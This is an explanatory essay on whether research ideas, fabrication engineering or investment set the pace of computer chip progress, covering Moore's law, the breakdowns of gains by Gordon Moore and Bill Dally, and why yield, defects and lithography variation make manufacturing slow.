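# Whether ideas or fabrication engineering set the pace of computer hardware progress

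## What Moore's law measures and how a chip is made

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, originally every year and later about every two years. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. Most of its components are transistors, tiny switches that engineers use to build arithmetic units and memory. Chips have improved exponentially since the 1960s, and people who study the industry still disagree about whether research ideas, factory engineering or money set the pace.

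Suppose every engineer at a chip company could think a thousand times faster, while machines, chemical reactions and construction ran at their ordinary speed. How much sooner would the next chip arrive? The answer matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence, because AI systems run on chips and may come to do much of the engineers' thinking. Better AI could then design better chips, which would run better AI. The speed of this feedback loop depends on how much of chipmaking is thinking and how much is waiting for physical processes.

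### What Moore observed

In 1965 Gordon Moore directed research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chipmaker. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points, covering the years 1959 to 1964, and extended it for a decade. The points showed the number of components per circuit at which each component cost least, not the size of the largest circuits anyone could build.

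Gordon Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explained why the cost per component is lowest at a certain number of components per circuit. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each costs less. But yield (the share of manufactured chips that work) drops as circuits grow, and past some size the failures cost more than adding components saves. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 manufacturing cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975.

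Moore's original law concerned cost as much as size, and it already took factory performance into account. Moore thought yields could be raised as far as anyone was willing to pay for, without fundamental research: "Only the engineering effort is needed." People who credit fabrication engineering for progress can cite that line, but he wrote it when a single transistor took up a square two-thousandths of an inch on a side, much larger than today's.

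In 1975, after reviewing where the gains had come from, Moore slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law*, the popular 18-month version came from David House, an Intel executive, and Moore never formally agreed to it.

### Other measures of progress, and how fast they move now

People also apply "Moore's law" loosely to several other quantities. Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit of area, and a larger chip can hold more components at the same density. Clock speed is the number of cycles a circuit completes each second. Energy efficiency is the amount of computing done per unit of electricity. Price-performance is the number of computing operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys. These quantities used to rise together, because smaller circuits could also run faster at the same power per unit of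 area, but they no longer do.

Density and speed depend heavily on the process generation. Each generation is a complete manufacturing recipe for chips, sold under a name such as "3 nanometre", which no longer gives the size of any particular part of the chip. The leading manufacturer is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). According to TSMC, its 7-nanometre generation reached volume production in 2018, 5-nanometre in 2020, 3-nanometre in 2022 and 2-nanometre in the last quarter of 2025. The next full step, A14, is due in 2028. The gains below come from TSMC's product pages, its statement on A14, and two Tom's Hardware reports, *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips* and *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

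| Step | Density of logic circuits | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm to 3 nm (N3E version) | about 1.6 times | about 20% higher | over 30% lower |
| 3 nm (N3E version) to 2 nm | up to 1.2 times | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower |
| 2 nm to A14 | 1.23 times | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower |

The two latest density gains work out to between 6 and 9% a year, given the two and a half to three years between generations. Doubling every two years would require 41% a year. Speed at constant power rises by perhaps 3 to 6% a year. Someone who judged computer hardware by these two columns alone would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

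A company training an AI model has a limited budget and supply of electricity, so price-performance and energy efficiency determine how much computing it gets. Density and clock speed matter to it only as far as they improve those two.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, with an uncertainty range of 36 to 66%. At 49%, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. It measured performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so switching to shorter, less precise numbers does not by itself raise a chip's measured performance. Real workloads fall short of the peak by varying amounts.

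The average also combines two very different rates of growth. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new family of chips from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. Three years of data that include one big product change are weak evidence of a trend. For the longer period since the early 2010s, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a doubling time of roughly 2.5 years, or growth of about 32% a year, which is probably the safer figure to use.

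The same overview puts the gain in energy efficiency at roughly 40% a year. Its example is Nvidia's B200 chip of 2024, which does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year. Both rates are much higher than the latest process generations alone would allow, since a 25 to 30% cut in power every three years improves efficiency by only 10 to 13% a year. The periods do not match exactly, but that cannot explain such a large difference, and changes in chip architecture and number formats must account for much of it.

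The total supply of AI computing grows even faster, because buyers keep spending more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold a year. Dividing that by the 1.49-fold gain in price-performance implies that spending rises about 1.7-fold a year. By this rough estimate, higher spending accounts for somewhat more than half of the growth, and better hardware for the rest.

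### From architecture to tape-out

Chip design means deciding what circuits a chip contains and how to lay them out. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips but have no factories that can make them. Intel and Samsung design and manufacture chips. TSMC manufactures other firms' designs under contract.

Engineers first choose the chip's architecture, which sets how many arithmetic units it will have, how much memory will sit close to them and what will connect the parts. They then describe the logic in detail, designing some blocks themselves and licensing others, and specialised software turns the description into a physical layout. They design for one process generation, following rules that the manufacturer supplies, so moving to another generation can require a great deal of new design work. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's customers will need new tools and methods for its A14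 process, whereas a later variant, A13, will accept A14 designs almost unchanged but increase density by only about 6%.

Grunewald and Phenicie report in *How AI Chips Are Made* that designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to people familiar with the work. They also report that the first four generations of Google's AI chip, the TPU, came 27, 15 and 15 months apart. Those intervals are an imperfect guide to design time, since one project can start before the previous one ends.

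Much of this time goes into checking the design. Engineers simulate the circuit, scan its code for errors and prove mathematically that certain parts behave as intended. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with 604 participants, found that checking took roughly half of project time and that most projects were running late. Only 5% of the respondents who make chips of this kind said that their first silicon worked as it should, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to Siemens' companion post, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Siemens sells software for checking designs, and the steep fall may partly reflect who answered. But even by the 2024 figure, about six projects in seven failed to get the chip right the first time.

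Tape-out is the moment when the designer sends the finished design to the factory. Correcting a mistake in the circuit after that usually means making new chips, which takes months.

### From tape-out to a working product

The design first becomes a set of photomasks, which work like stencils, each holding the pattern for one layer of the chip. The factory builds the layers on wafers, polished discs of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. For each layer, machines deposit a material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through the mask, develop the exposed pattern and etch away what the pattern leaves uncovered. Printing patterns with light this way is called lithography. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and clean it before the next layer begins. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and ASML's *How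 microchips are made* explains that they must all line up with nanometre precision.

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print a chip's finest layers. Each machine could cost $150 million in 2021. TSMC uses them to fabricate nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), the American trade body, reported that processing a wafer takes 400 to 1,400 steps, depending on the product. It gave an average time of about 12 weeks, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Much of this work has to happen in sequence because each layer is built on the one beneath it.

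Machines then test the finished wafer and cut it into individual chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates the leading AI chip designers' share of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity, allows one to four weeks for this stage. Packaging, final assembly and a last round of tests take about eight weeks more. Packaging used to mean mainly protecting the chip and adding electrical connections. For AI chips it now includes mounting the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of that memory in 2025, and a similar share of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. A shortage of either can limit the supply of AI hardware even when factories make more than enough processors.

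Adding the stages together, one pass through manufacturing at an advanced process generation takes 23 to 32 weeks.

Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, illustrates this timeline. By late August 2025 the chips had taped out and TSMC was producing them (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*). Customers received their first samples six months later, in February 2026, which is about how long a single pass should take (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*). Production built up during the spring, and the first commercial systems shipped in August (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion (Observer, *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips*, 2026).

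So about a year passed between tape-out and the first sales, even though the company had strong reason to hurry. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* estimates that a three-month delay in this market can cost billions of dollars.

### What a thousandfold speed-up would leave

These figures give a crude first answer to the question about the faster engineers. If a chip takes a year to design and another year to go from tape-out to sale, engineers who thought a thousand times faster would finish the design in about nine hours. If nothing else changed, the chip would go on sale after about one year instead of two.

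The sum is wrong in both directions. Some of the design year goes into simulations, which are limited by computer speed rather than by how fast engineers work. Some of the year after tape-out is spent thinking, since people have to trace faults in the samples and get software running on them. The sum also covers only one chip, made with an existing recipe.

Process development is the experimental work that turns a new manufacturing recipe into one that works in volume. Together with equipment building and factory operation, it makes up fabrication engineering. TSMC's recent process generations have come two to three years apart, but it is impossible to tell from the interval alone how the time was spent or whose schedule determined it. For example, the A16 generation has moved from 2026 to 2027 on TSMC's roadmap. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president, said that the process would be ready in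 2026 and that the start of volume production depended on customers.

There are three main accounts of what set the pace of hardware progress. One is that ideas did. On this account, chips improved when researchers and designers found better transistors, circuits and methods, and factories then adopted them. If that is right, faster thinking would make most future improvements arrive sooner.

Another account is that fabrication engineering mainly set the pace. In this view, ideas often existed years before anyone could manufacture them, and the time went into running experiments, building machines and slowly raising yield. If so, faster thinking would help only where nobody was waiting for a physical result.

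The remaining account is that money and planning set the pace, because firms invested what they expected the market to repay and timed their work to match their suppliers and rivals. On this view, Moore's law was partly a shared timetable, which the Computer History Museum calls a "self-fulfilling prophecy", and the industry produced both ideas and working factories roughly when it had agreed to pay for them.

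## How much past progress came from cleverness and how much from finer manufacturing

In 1975 Gordon Moore, by then at Intel, found that bigger chips and finer lines explained more than half of the growth in components per chip. In 2023 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, attributed about an eighth of the growth in AI chip speed to the manufacturing process. They measured different things over different periods, so they could both be right. But neither sorted progress specifically into ideas and fabrication engineering, which are harder to separate than they seem.

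### Where ideas end and engineering begins

An idea is a new way of doing something that its inventor can write down and other people can copy. Fabrication engineering makes a known thing work reliably and cheaply in volume. Some cases are clear: a shorter format for storing numbers is an idea, and raising the yield of an existing chip from 60% to 80% is fabrication engineering. Many improvements fall between the two.

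TSMC's 2-nanometre transistor required both a new idea and fabrication engineering. It replaced the FinFET, in which current runs through an upright fin of silicon, with a gate-all-around transistor. Its gate, the electrode that switches the current on and off, surrounds thin sheets of silicon on all sides. That shape is an idea, because anyone can copy it from a drawing. But designers also want versions of the transistor that switch on at different voltages, such as a low-voltage one where they need speed. According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC offers six such levels, and tuning them is harder than it was in a FinFET. Getting all six right across billions of transistors takes fabrication engineering that a drawing doesn't show.

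A better light source is harder to classify as cleverness or manufacturing. Physicists knew long before there were chips that shorter wavelengths print finer lines. But Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, warned that lines narrower than about 0.2 micrometres would need wavelengths that almost every material absorbs, and that focusing, surface flatness and light-sensitive coatings would become formidable problems. The guiding idea is simple, but solving these problems takes many more ideas, and somebody has to build and test most of them before anyone knows whether they work.

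Engineers also find some recipes by trial and error. Suppose they process several hundred wafers at different temperatures and gas pressures, and one combination works for reasons nobody understands. The recipe fits on an index card, so it is an idea by the test of copying, but the engineers could not have found it by thinking alone. The pace of progress depends less on what they found than on how they found it, especially whether they had to wait for physical results. It makes sense to call the finished recipe an idea and count the months of experiments as fabrication engineering.

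### Moore's accounting of 1975

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, asked how long the number of components on the most complex chips could keep doubling every year. He began with the first planar transistor of 1959, a single component made flat in the surface of the silicon, and ended with a 1975 memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. Doubling every year for those 16 years multiplies the number of components by about 65,000.

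Over the same years, the area of the largest chips grew about 20-fold. Lines narrowed from about 25 micrometres in the first integrated circuits of 1961 to 5 micrometres in the 1975 memory chip. Components shrink in both length and width, so density rises with the square of the reduction. From the overall trend, Moore put this gain at 32-fold. Larger chips and finer lines together account for a 640-fold increase, leaving a factor of about 100, which he attributed to "device and circuit cleverness".

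Since these factors multiply, the fair way to compare them is to count doublings (that is, take logarithms). A factor of 32 is five doublings, which is 31% of sixteen doublings.

| Source of the gain, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 27% |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 | 5.0 | 31% |
| Device and circuit cleverness | about 100 | 6.7 | 42% |
| Total | about 65,000 | 16 | 100% |

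Moore wrote that cleverness had mattered more than either larger chips or finer lines alone, but those two factors together account for 58% of the progress. In his 1995 lecture, he recalled having described an even split between cleverness and the two size factors, and said that a closer look gave the size factors "more like 60 percent". He had not pressed the point because he did not think the data were good enough.

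He was right to be careful, because the share for cleverness is whatever the other factors leave unexplained, so any error in their numbers changes it. The figure of 65,000 is the number of components that annual doubling would have produced, but Moore later counted only about 32,000 on the 1975 memory chip. With that count, the factor for cleverness falls to 50 and its share to 38%.

Some of the cleverness also changed what factories had to make. In 1995 Moore gave two examples. Better ways of isolating neighbouring components had removed much of the unused area, and metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistors, the type that nearly all chips now use, had allowed tighter packing. Both still count as ideas, because people could write them down and copy them.

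### The forecast and what came of it

Moore expected the gains from cleverness to run out. The 1975 memory chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), which passes packets of charge from cell to cell. Its cells don't need individual electrical contacts, so they can be packed at the minimum spacing with hardly any wasted area. Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, or two more doublings. After that, growth would depend only on chip size and line width, so he predicted that it would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

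Growth slowed at once. Moore explained in 1995 that he had allowed five years for the slowdown because he knew Intel had larger CCD memories on the way. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles from a chip's own packaging could wipe out stored bits. CCDs were especially sensitive to this, and the new memories never reached the market.

Moore's breakdown of past growth predicted later growth better than his forecast did. Larger chips and finer lines alone had supplied 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. According to the 1995 lecture, growth since 1975 had followed that rate very closely, and more closely than the two-year doubling he had forecast. Line widths had stayed almost exactly on their old trend for 35 years, and chip area had fallen only slightly below its own. This is good evidence for Moore's breakdown, because when the third contributor ran out, growth dropped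 to about the rate that the other two had been supplying and stayed there for two decades.

Cleverness later mattered more again, at least for logic circuits, whose layout is less regular than a memory's and wastes more space. Cadence, which sells chip design software, lists the steps engineers took once shrinking alone no longer delivered faster chips at the same power. They strained the silicon, then adopted the FinFET, and then turned to design-technology co-optimisation, in which chip designers and process engineers change the layout and the manufacturing process together. They get a one-time gain from each such change, such as adding a process feature that lets them make every standard cell (a small ready-made block of logic) slightly shorter.

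TSMC's *What is DTCO?* credits co-optimisation with a big part in the performance gains of its last few generations. One method is to remove fins, which can continue only until one is left. Nenni (2025), in *TSMC's Innovations in Physical Design for Semiconductor Scaling*, recounts a 2017 talk in which TSMC's LC Lu said the company went from three or four fins at 16 nanometres to two at 7 nanometres because the spacing of fins, gates and wires was shrinking more slowly. Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* reports that TSMC is also using co-optimisation to improve the follow-on versions of its 2-nanometre process, which has gate-all-around transistors.

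On-chip memory cells have no wasted space to remove, so, as Moore argued about CCDs, they can shrink only as fast as manufacturing allows. TechInsights' *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?*, an analysis of chip layouts, found that removing fins kept logic cells on their earlier trend, while memory cells, which could not use this method, had fallen behind since 2018.

### Dally's accounting of AI chips

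Dally measured arithmetic speed instead of counting components. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a keynote at the Hot Chips conference, compared how fast single Nvidia chips could run trained AI models. The speed rose from about 4 trillion operations per second on a 2012 chip to 4,000 trillion on the H100, roughly a thousandfold gain in ten years. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) added Nvidia's Blackwell chip at 20,000 trillion, a 5,000-fold gain in twelve years. Dally broke the gain into factors, and used the same breakdown in a lecture in Singapore, part of the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). The shares below come from taking logarithms of his factors.

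| Source of the gain | Ten years to the H100 | Share | Twelve years to Blackwell | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
| More work per instruction | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Two pieces of silicon in one chip | – | – | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 1,000 | 100% | 4,800 | 100% |

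Shorter numbers help because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its energy use grows roughly with the square of their length. The 2012 chip used 32-bit numbers for AI because Nvidia had designed it for graphics and scientific computing. Neural networks turned out to work with 16 bits, then 8, and now 4.

Instructions that do more arithmetic save energy by spreading the overhead across more operations. Before a chip does any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers to work on. Dally estimates that this takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an older manufacturing process, twenty times the 1.5 picojoules used by a single multiplication and addition. In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies and adds small matrices. It performs 128 operations using about 110 picojoules, and the overhead is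 still about 30.

The remaining two factors are skipping zeros and using more silicon. Trained networks contain many values close to zero, and since 2020 Nvidia's chips have been able to skip two of every four values if software has already set them to zero. Dally said Nvidia "kind of cheated" with Blackwell by joining two pieces of silicon, each about as large as a lithography machine can print.

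These round numbers are rough estimates. The Next Platform (2023), reporting on a talk Dally gave earlier that year, listed only a factor of 4 for shorter numbers and 100 for architecture. The difference is probably because going from 32 bits to 8 cuts a multiplier's energy about 16-fold, but cuts the energy needed to move numbers around the chip only fourfold. Dally's 2024 slides also put the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold, so a Blackwell chip must draw about four times as much power as the 2012 chip. The second piece of silicon explains half of that increase. The other four factors multiply to 2,400, nearly twice the reported efficiency gain, so either one of them is too high or some of the speed came from using more power.

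Nvidia, which has no factories, also has an interest in the answer. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), on the company's blog, contrasts the ingenuity of Nvidia's engineers with an earlier generation's reliance on the physics of ever smaller chips.

### Is 2.5 too little credit for manufacturing?

Both versions of the 2023 breakdown give the process a factor of 2.5, but it is debatable whether that factor measures the right thing. Dally said in the Singapore lecture that he judges a process by performance per watt. The spacing of the metal wires had shrunk by a little less than a factor of three between the 28- and 4-nanometre generations, and he took this as confirmation that the gain was small. But a threefold reduction in both directions makes room for up to nine times as many circuits in the same area.

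*Programmable Accelerators* (Pellauer, 2024) reports that Nvidia's 2014 chip had 7.1 billion transistors and its 2020 chip had 54.2 billion, 7.6 times as many, though part of the increase came from larger chips. An instruction that performs 128 operations at once is useful only if the chip has enough multipliers to carry them out, so some of the gain that Dally attributes to instructions depended on transistors that finer manufacturing supplied. If finer manufacturing were credited with the whole 7.6-fold increase, its share of the thousandfold gain would be 29% instead of 13%.

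Performance per watt is still a reasonable measure, because a chip can hold more transistors than its power supply and cooling allow it to run at full speed. The choice of measure depends on whether power or space would have limited the designers first, and both have been constraints in the past ten years.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, gave transistors much fuller credit and got nearly the opposite result. They used the datasheets of about 2,600 processors to estimate how much a chip should improve from having more and better transistors. Then they divided the actual improvement by that estimate and took the result as the designers' contribution. In Bitcoin-mining chips, speed per unit of area rose 510-fold. Transistors accounted for a factor of 307 and design for 1.7, so in logarithmic terms more than 90% of the gain came from transistors. Frame rates in video games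 rose four- to sixfold on graphics chips between 2011 and 2017, and design contributed a factor between 0.95 and 1.44, where a value below 1 means that newer designs made slightly worse use of their transistors.

Part of the contrast with Dally comes from the method, but the task probably matters more. A Bitcoin miner computes one fixed function and must get it exactly right, so designers can't save work by using less precise numbers. The miners were also specialised chips from the beginning. Nvidia's 2012 chip wasn't designed for the job it was doing, so there was a lot of waste to remove, and removing it took new ideas far more than finer manufacturing. If that explanation is right, gains from design should be largest soon after a new use appears and shrink as chips are adapted to it.

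### How much slack is left

Moore's reasoning about CCDs suggests checking Dally's factors by how much waste each can still remove. Changes to instructions once supplied a factor of 12.5, but little waste remains there. Dally said in Singapore that instruction overhead in Nvidia's current chips is about 11% of the useful work, so eliminating it entirely would save only about a tenth of the energy.

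Number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number is down to a single bit. If each halving doubles a chip's speed, as it usually does, those two would make chips four times faster, the same factor Moore allowed for cleverness in 1975. If each halving cuts energy fourfold, as Dally's account of the multiplier implies, the two would cut it sixteenfold.

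Using four-bit numbers already takes some ingenuity, because each can have only 16 different values. The Next Platform quotes Dally as saying that accuracy drops steeply with plain rounding to four bits. Nvidia's current format gives each group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes up four and a half bits on average. Engineers also cut off rare extreme values, so that the 16 available values can be closer together where most of the numbers are. According to Dally, choosing the cut-off well makes four bits almost as accurate as six. Nvidia describes the work behind such formats as extensive, since it involves the silicon, many software libraries and new ways of training models. That work is mostly design and software rather than fabrication engineering, and people could do it faster if they thought faster.

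Dally does not accept that one bit is the minimum, since some coding methods average less than one bit per symbol, and he expects cleverness to keep helping. But he also said that the easy steps are over and that going below four bits will be harder. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) go further in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calling it implausible that numbers can keep getting shorter, for both physical and functional reasons.

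Their study also gives some idea of how fast chips would have improved without shorter numbers. They collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025 and found that speed with 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years. "Huang's law", a popular trend line named after Nvidia's chief executive, mixes number lengths and gives a doubling every 0.8 years. So progress would have been much slower, but still quick. Even the 1.43-year figure includes some gain from shorter numbers, because chips before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware and Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for them.

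In 2024 Dally expected another tenfold gain in efficiency from number formats, skipping zeros and moving data less. (He also hoped for a gain of 10 to 100 times from better AI models, but that would come from software.) Efficiency had doubled about ten times in the previous twelve years. At that pace, a tenfold gain, or 3.3 doublings, would take roughly four years. In Singapore he still saw room for "a bunch of doublings" and gave no limit.

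Once designers have removed the waste, they need more transistors to make chips faster, and density is now rising by less than 10% a year. In *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) modelled the eight process generations after 3 nanometres. They found that if designers keep to current approaches and want gains like those of the past, chip area will have to grow at least 78-fold and manufacturing cost at least 117-fold. Nobody will pay for that, so either the gains will shrink or designers will have to find other approaches. Yu and Wentzlaff consider one such approach, stacking layers of circuits, which produces more heat in the same space.

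### Where a gain appears and what caused it

A more basic objection to all these breakdowns is that they show where on the chip each gain appeared, but not what caused it. Finer lines needed inventions too. In 1995 Moore credited the growth in chip area partly to optical projection, in which a machine projects the pattern onto the wafer instead of printing it by direct contact. This reduced defects, which made larger chips affordable. Projection was clearly an idea, yet the 1975 accounting puts its effect under "larger chips". A breakdown can just as easily credit an idea with a gain that also depended on fabrication. Moore recalled that the planar transistor went untried for a couple of years until his colleagues could line up four mask layers.

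Moore's 42% therefore can't be read as the share of progress due to ideas, or Dally's 13% as the share due to fabrication engineering. Ideas must have caused more than 42% of the growth in Moore's period, since the other two factors also include some of them, but nobody has measured how much more. The shares also can't simply be added together, because most of the clever ideas would have been of no use without finer lines, and some of the benefit of finer lines depended on clever ideas.

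The objection is weaker where manufacturing hardly changed. Nvidia made its main AI chips of 2016, 2017 and 2018 with closely related processes, which Dally groups together as 16-nanometre. On his chart, speed rises from 21 to 261 trillion operations per second over those two years, a factor of 12. Some of that gain came from larger chips. The rest came mainly from matrix instructions and shorter numbers, neither of which needed a new process generation. So ideas alone produced very large gains, at least for AI chips in those years.

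Nobody can run the same comparison for finer lines, because every new process generation combines new inventions with years of factory work. Line widths shrank at a steady exponential rate for 35 years. This could mean that inventions arrived steadily, or that there were always enough of them and factories took a fairly constant time to make each one work.

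## Why manufacturing at tight tolerances is slow

There are good technical reasons to expect factories to need a long and fairly constant time to put each new invention into production. A chip works only if almost everything in it works, so engineers have to get every step nearly perfect before they have anything to sell. They also often wait months to find out whether a change helped.

### Defects and chip size

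A defect is a flaw, such as a speck of dust or a gap in a wire, that stops a chip from working. Suppose defects land at random on a wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre. A chip of area A then has AD defects on average, and the share of chips with no defects at all, which is the yield Y, is

Y = exp(−AD)

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90.5% of 1-square-centimetre chips work. A chip of 8 square centimetres, which is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one piece, works only if all eight square centimetres are free of defects. Its yield is therefore 0.905 to the eighth power, or about 45%.

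| Defects per square centimetre | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

A process that is good enough for phone chips can be useless for the largest AI chips. Mature processes typically have 0.1 to 0.2 defects per square centimetre, according to TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process is finally running smoothly*. Cutting the defect rate from 0.2 to 0.1 more than doubles the number of large chips that work.

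In practice, the formula underestimates how many large chips work. Defects tend to cluster, so several land on one chip and none on its neighbours. Designers also put spare circuits in large chips and switch off the faulty ones. On the other hand, some chips without defects still fail because they run too slowly or use too much power.

Intel's 18A process, a rival to TSMC's 2-nanometre generation, shows how hard it is to interpret published figures. In November 2026 Intel's chief executive put its yield at 70% (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*), but he did not say what kind of yield he meant. In July the research firm BlueFin had estimated that 18A was probably already down to about 0.1 defects per square centimetre. At that density the formula gives 70% for a chip of 3.6 square centimetres, but Intel's first 18A product is a laptop processor,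 and those are usually much smaller. So either BlueFin was too optimistic or many chips were failing for other reasons. DonanımHaber's *Intel'in 18A üretim sürecinde kritik sorun çözüldü*, a Turkish news report, lists several possible causes, including variation within each wafer, packaging and reliability tests.

Samsung's 2-nanometre yield was reportedly around 55% in May (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). TSMC tends to publish the yield of a test memory instead. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* lists that yield for TSMC's 2-nanometre generation as over 50% in April 2023, over 80% in April 2024 and over 90% in May 2025. If the formula holds, the average number of fatal defects per test chip fell from about 0.7 to 0.1 over those 25 months, halving roughly every nine months. Volume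 production began about half a year later.

### A thousand steps

Even small failure rates add up over a whole process. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds on 99.9% of chips, only 37% of chips survive them all. Raising each step's success rate to 99.99% raises the survival rate to 90%.

A single bad step can waste the work of all the others. If a chip takes 1,000 steps and 999 are perfect but one fails half the time, half the chips fail. But if every step fails once in a thousand times, making one of them perfect raises the overall yield only from 36.77% to 36.81%, which is too small a gain for engineers to detect by counting working chips.

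If a limit of 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre is divided evenly among 1,000 steps, each step may cause only one fatal defect per 10,000 square centimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres, so this is one fatal defect for every 14 wafers. Wafers usually travel through a factory in lots of 25, so a lot would contain, on average, fewer than two fatal defects from any given step. An engineer who changed that step could not tell from one lot whether she had halved the number. To be reasonably sure, she would need about 340 wafers, or 14 lots, from each version of the step.

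In practice, a few steps usually cause many of the defects, and those steps are easier to study. But once engineers have fixed them, the remaining faults are rarer and take more wafers to find.

### Alignment and random variation

Poor alignment between layers can ruin a chip. If a metal plug lands slightly to one side of the wire it should touch, it may leave the circuit broken, or touch a neighbouring wire and cause a short. Engineers call the accuracy of this alignment "overlay".

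In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore recalled that the first planar transistor, from 1959, had an alignment tolerance of 2.5 thousandths of an inch, or about 64 micrometres. Chips today need nanometre precision, which is more than ten thousand times finer. Moore pointed out that overlay, the alignment of one layer with another, has to improve as fast as resolution for chipmakers to get the full benefit of finer lines. Otherwise designers have to leave wide margins around narrow lines. Overlay errors are difficult to correct because heating and new layers of material stretch and bend the wafer, so the error can vary across the wafer.

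Better machines can reduce alignment errors, but some variation comes from the light itself. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which took decades to reach factories, uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres in older machines. A photon, the smallest unit of light, carries more energy at a shorter wavelength, so an EUV machine delivers about one-fourteenth as many photons for the same total energy.

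Photons arrive at random, and the number that land on a spot typically varies by about the square root of the average. If a small spot receives 10,000 photons on average, the actual number will usually be within about 1% of that. With 14 times fewer photons, about 700, the typical variation is nearly 4%. Some spots therefore get too little light and others too much, which roughens the edges of lines and occasionally leaves a hole unopened.

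The light-sensitive coating adds more variation. An EUV photon absorbed by the coating knocks out an electron, which sets off a cascade of further electrons that blurs the pattern (*Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography*, 2026).

Very rare failures matter because a chip has so many parts. Suppose it has a billion contacts, the metal plugs that connect transistors to wires. If one contact in a billion fails at random, only 37% of chips have no failed contact. Raising that to 90% requires a failure rate of about one in ten billion. Doubling the amount of light used to print the contacts would reduce the relative variation in photon numbers by about 30%, but roughly double the exposure time on some of the most expensive machines in the factory.

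This problem is getting worse. The newest EUV machines, called high-NA, gather light over a wider angle and can print finer lines, but they increase random effects, according to *Image resolution enhancement for advanced semiconductor nodes* (2026). The paper warns that measuring small samples of each wafer may no longer be enough to control the process. It describes a fast scanning probe that can inspect up to a million pixels per second. If each pixel covered one square nanometre, scanning a whole wafer would take more than 2,000 years. Pixels with a hundred times the area would cut that to about 22 years. Engineers therefore have to choose which parts of a wafer to inspect, and they can miss a fault that occurs once in billions of places.

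### Faults that appear late

Engineers may learn of a mistake long after making it, as with the gate-all-around transistors in 2-nanometre chips. The factory first builds a stack of alternating silicon and silicon-germanium layers. Later it etches away the silicon-germanium, leaving thin sheets of silicon with gaps between them, and fills the gaps with the insulator and metal of the gate. Too little etching leaves unwanted material in the gaps, while too much thins or roughens the sheets. Uneven filling changes the voltage at which the transistor switches on.

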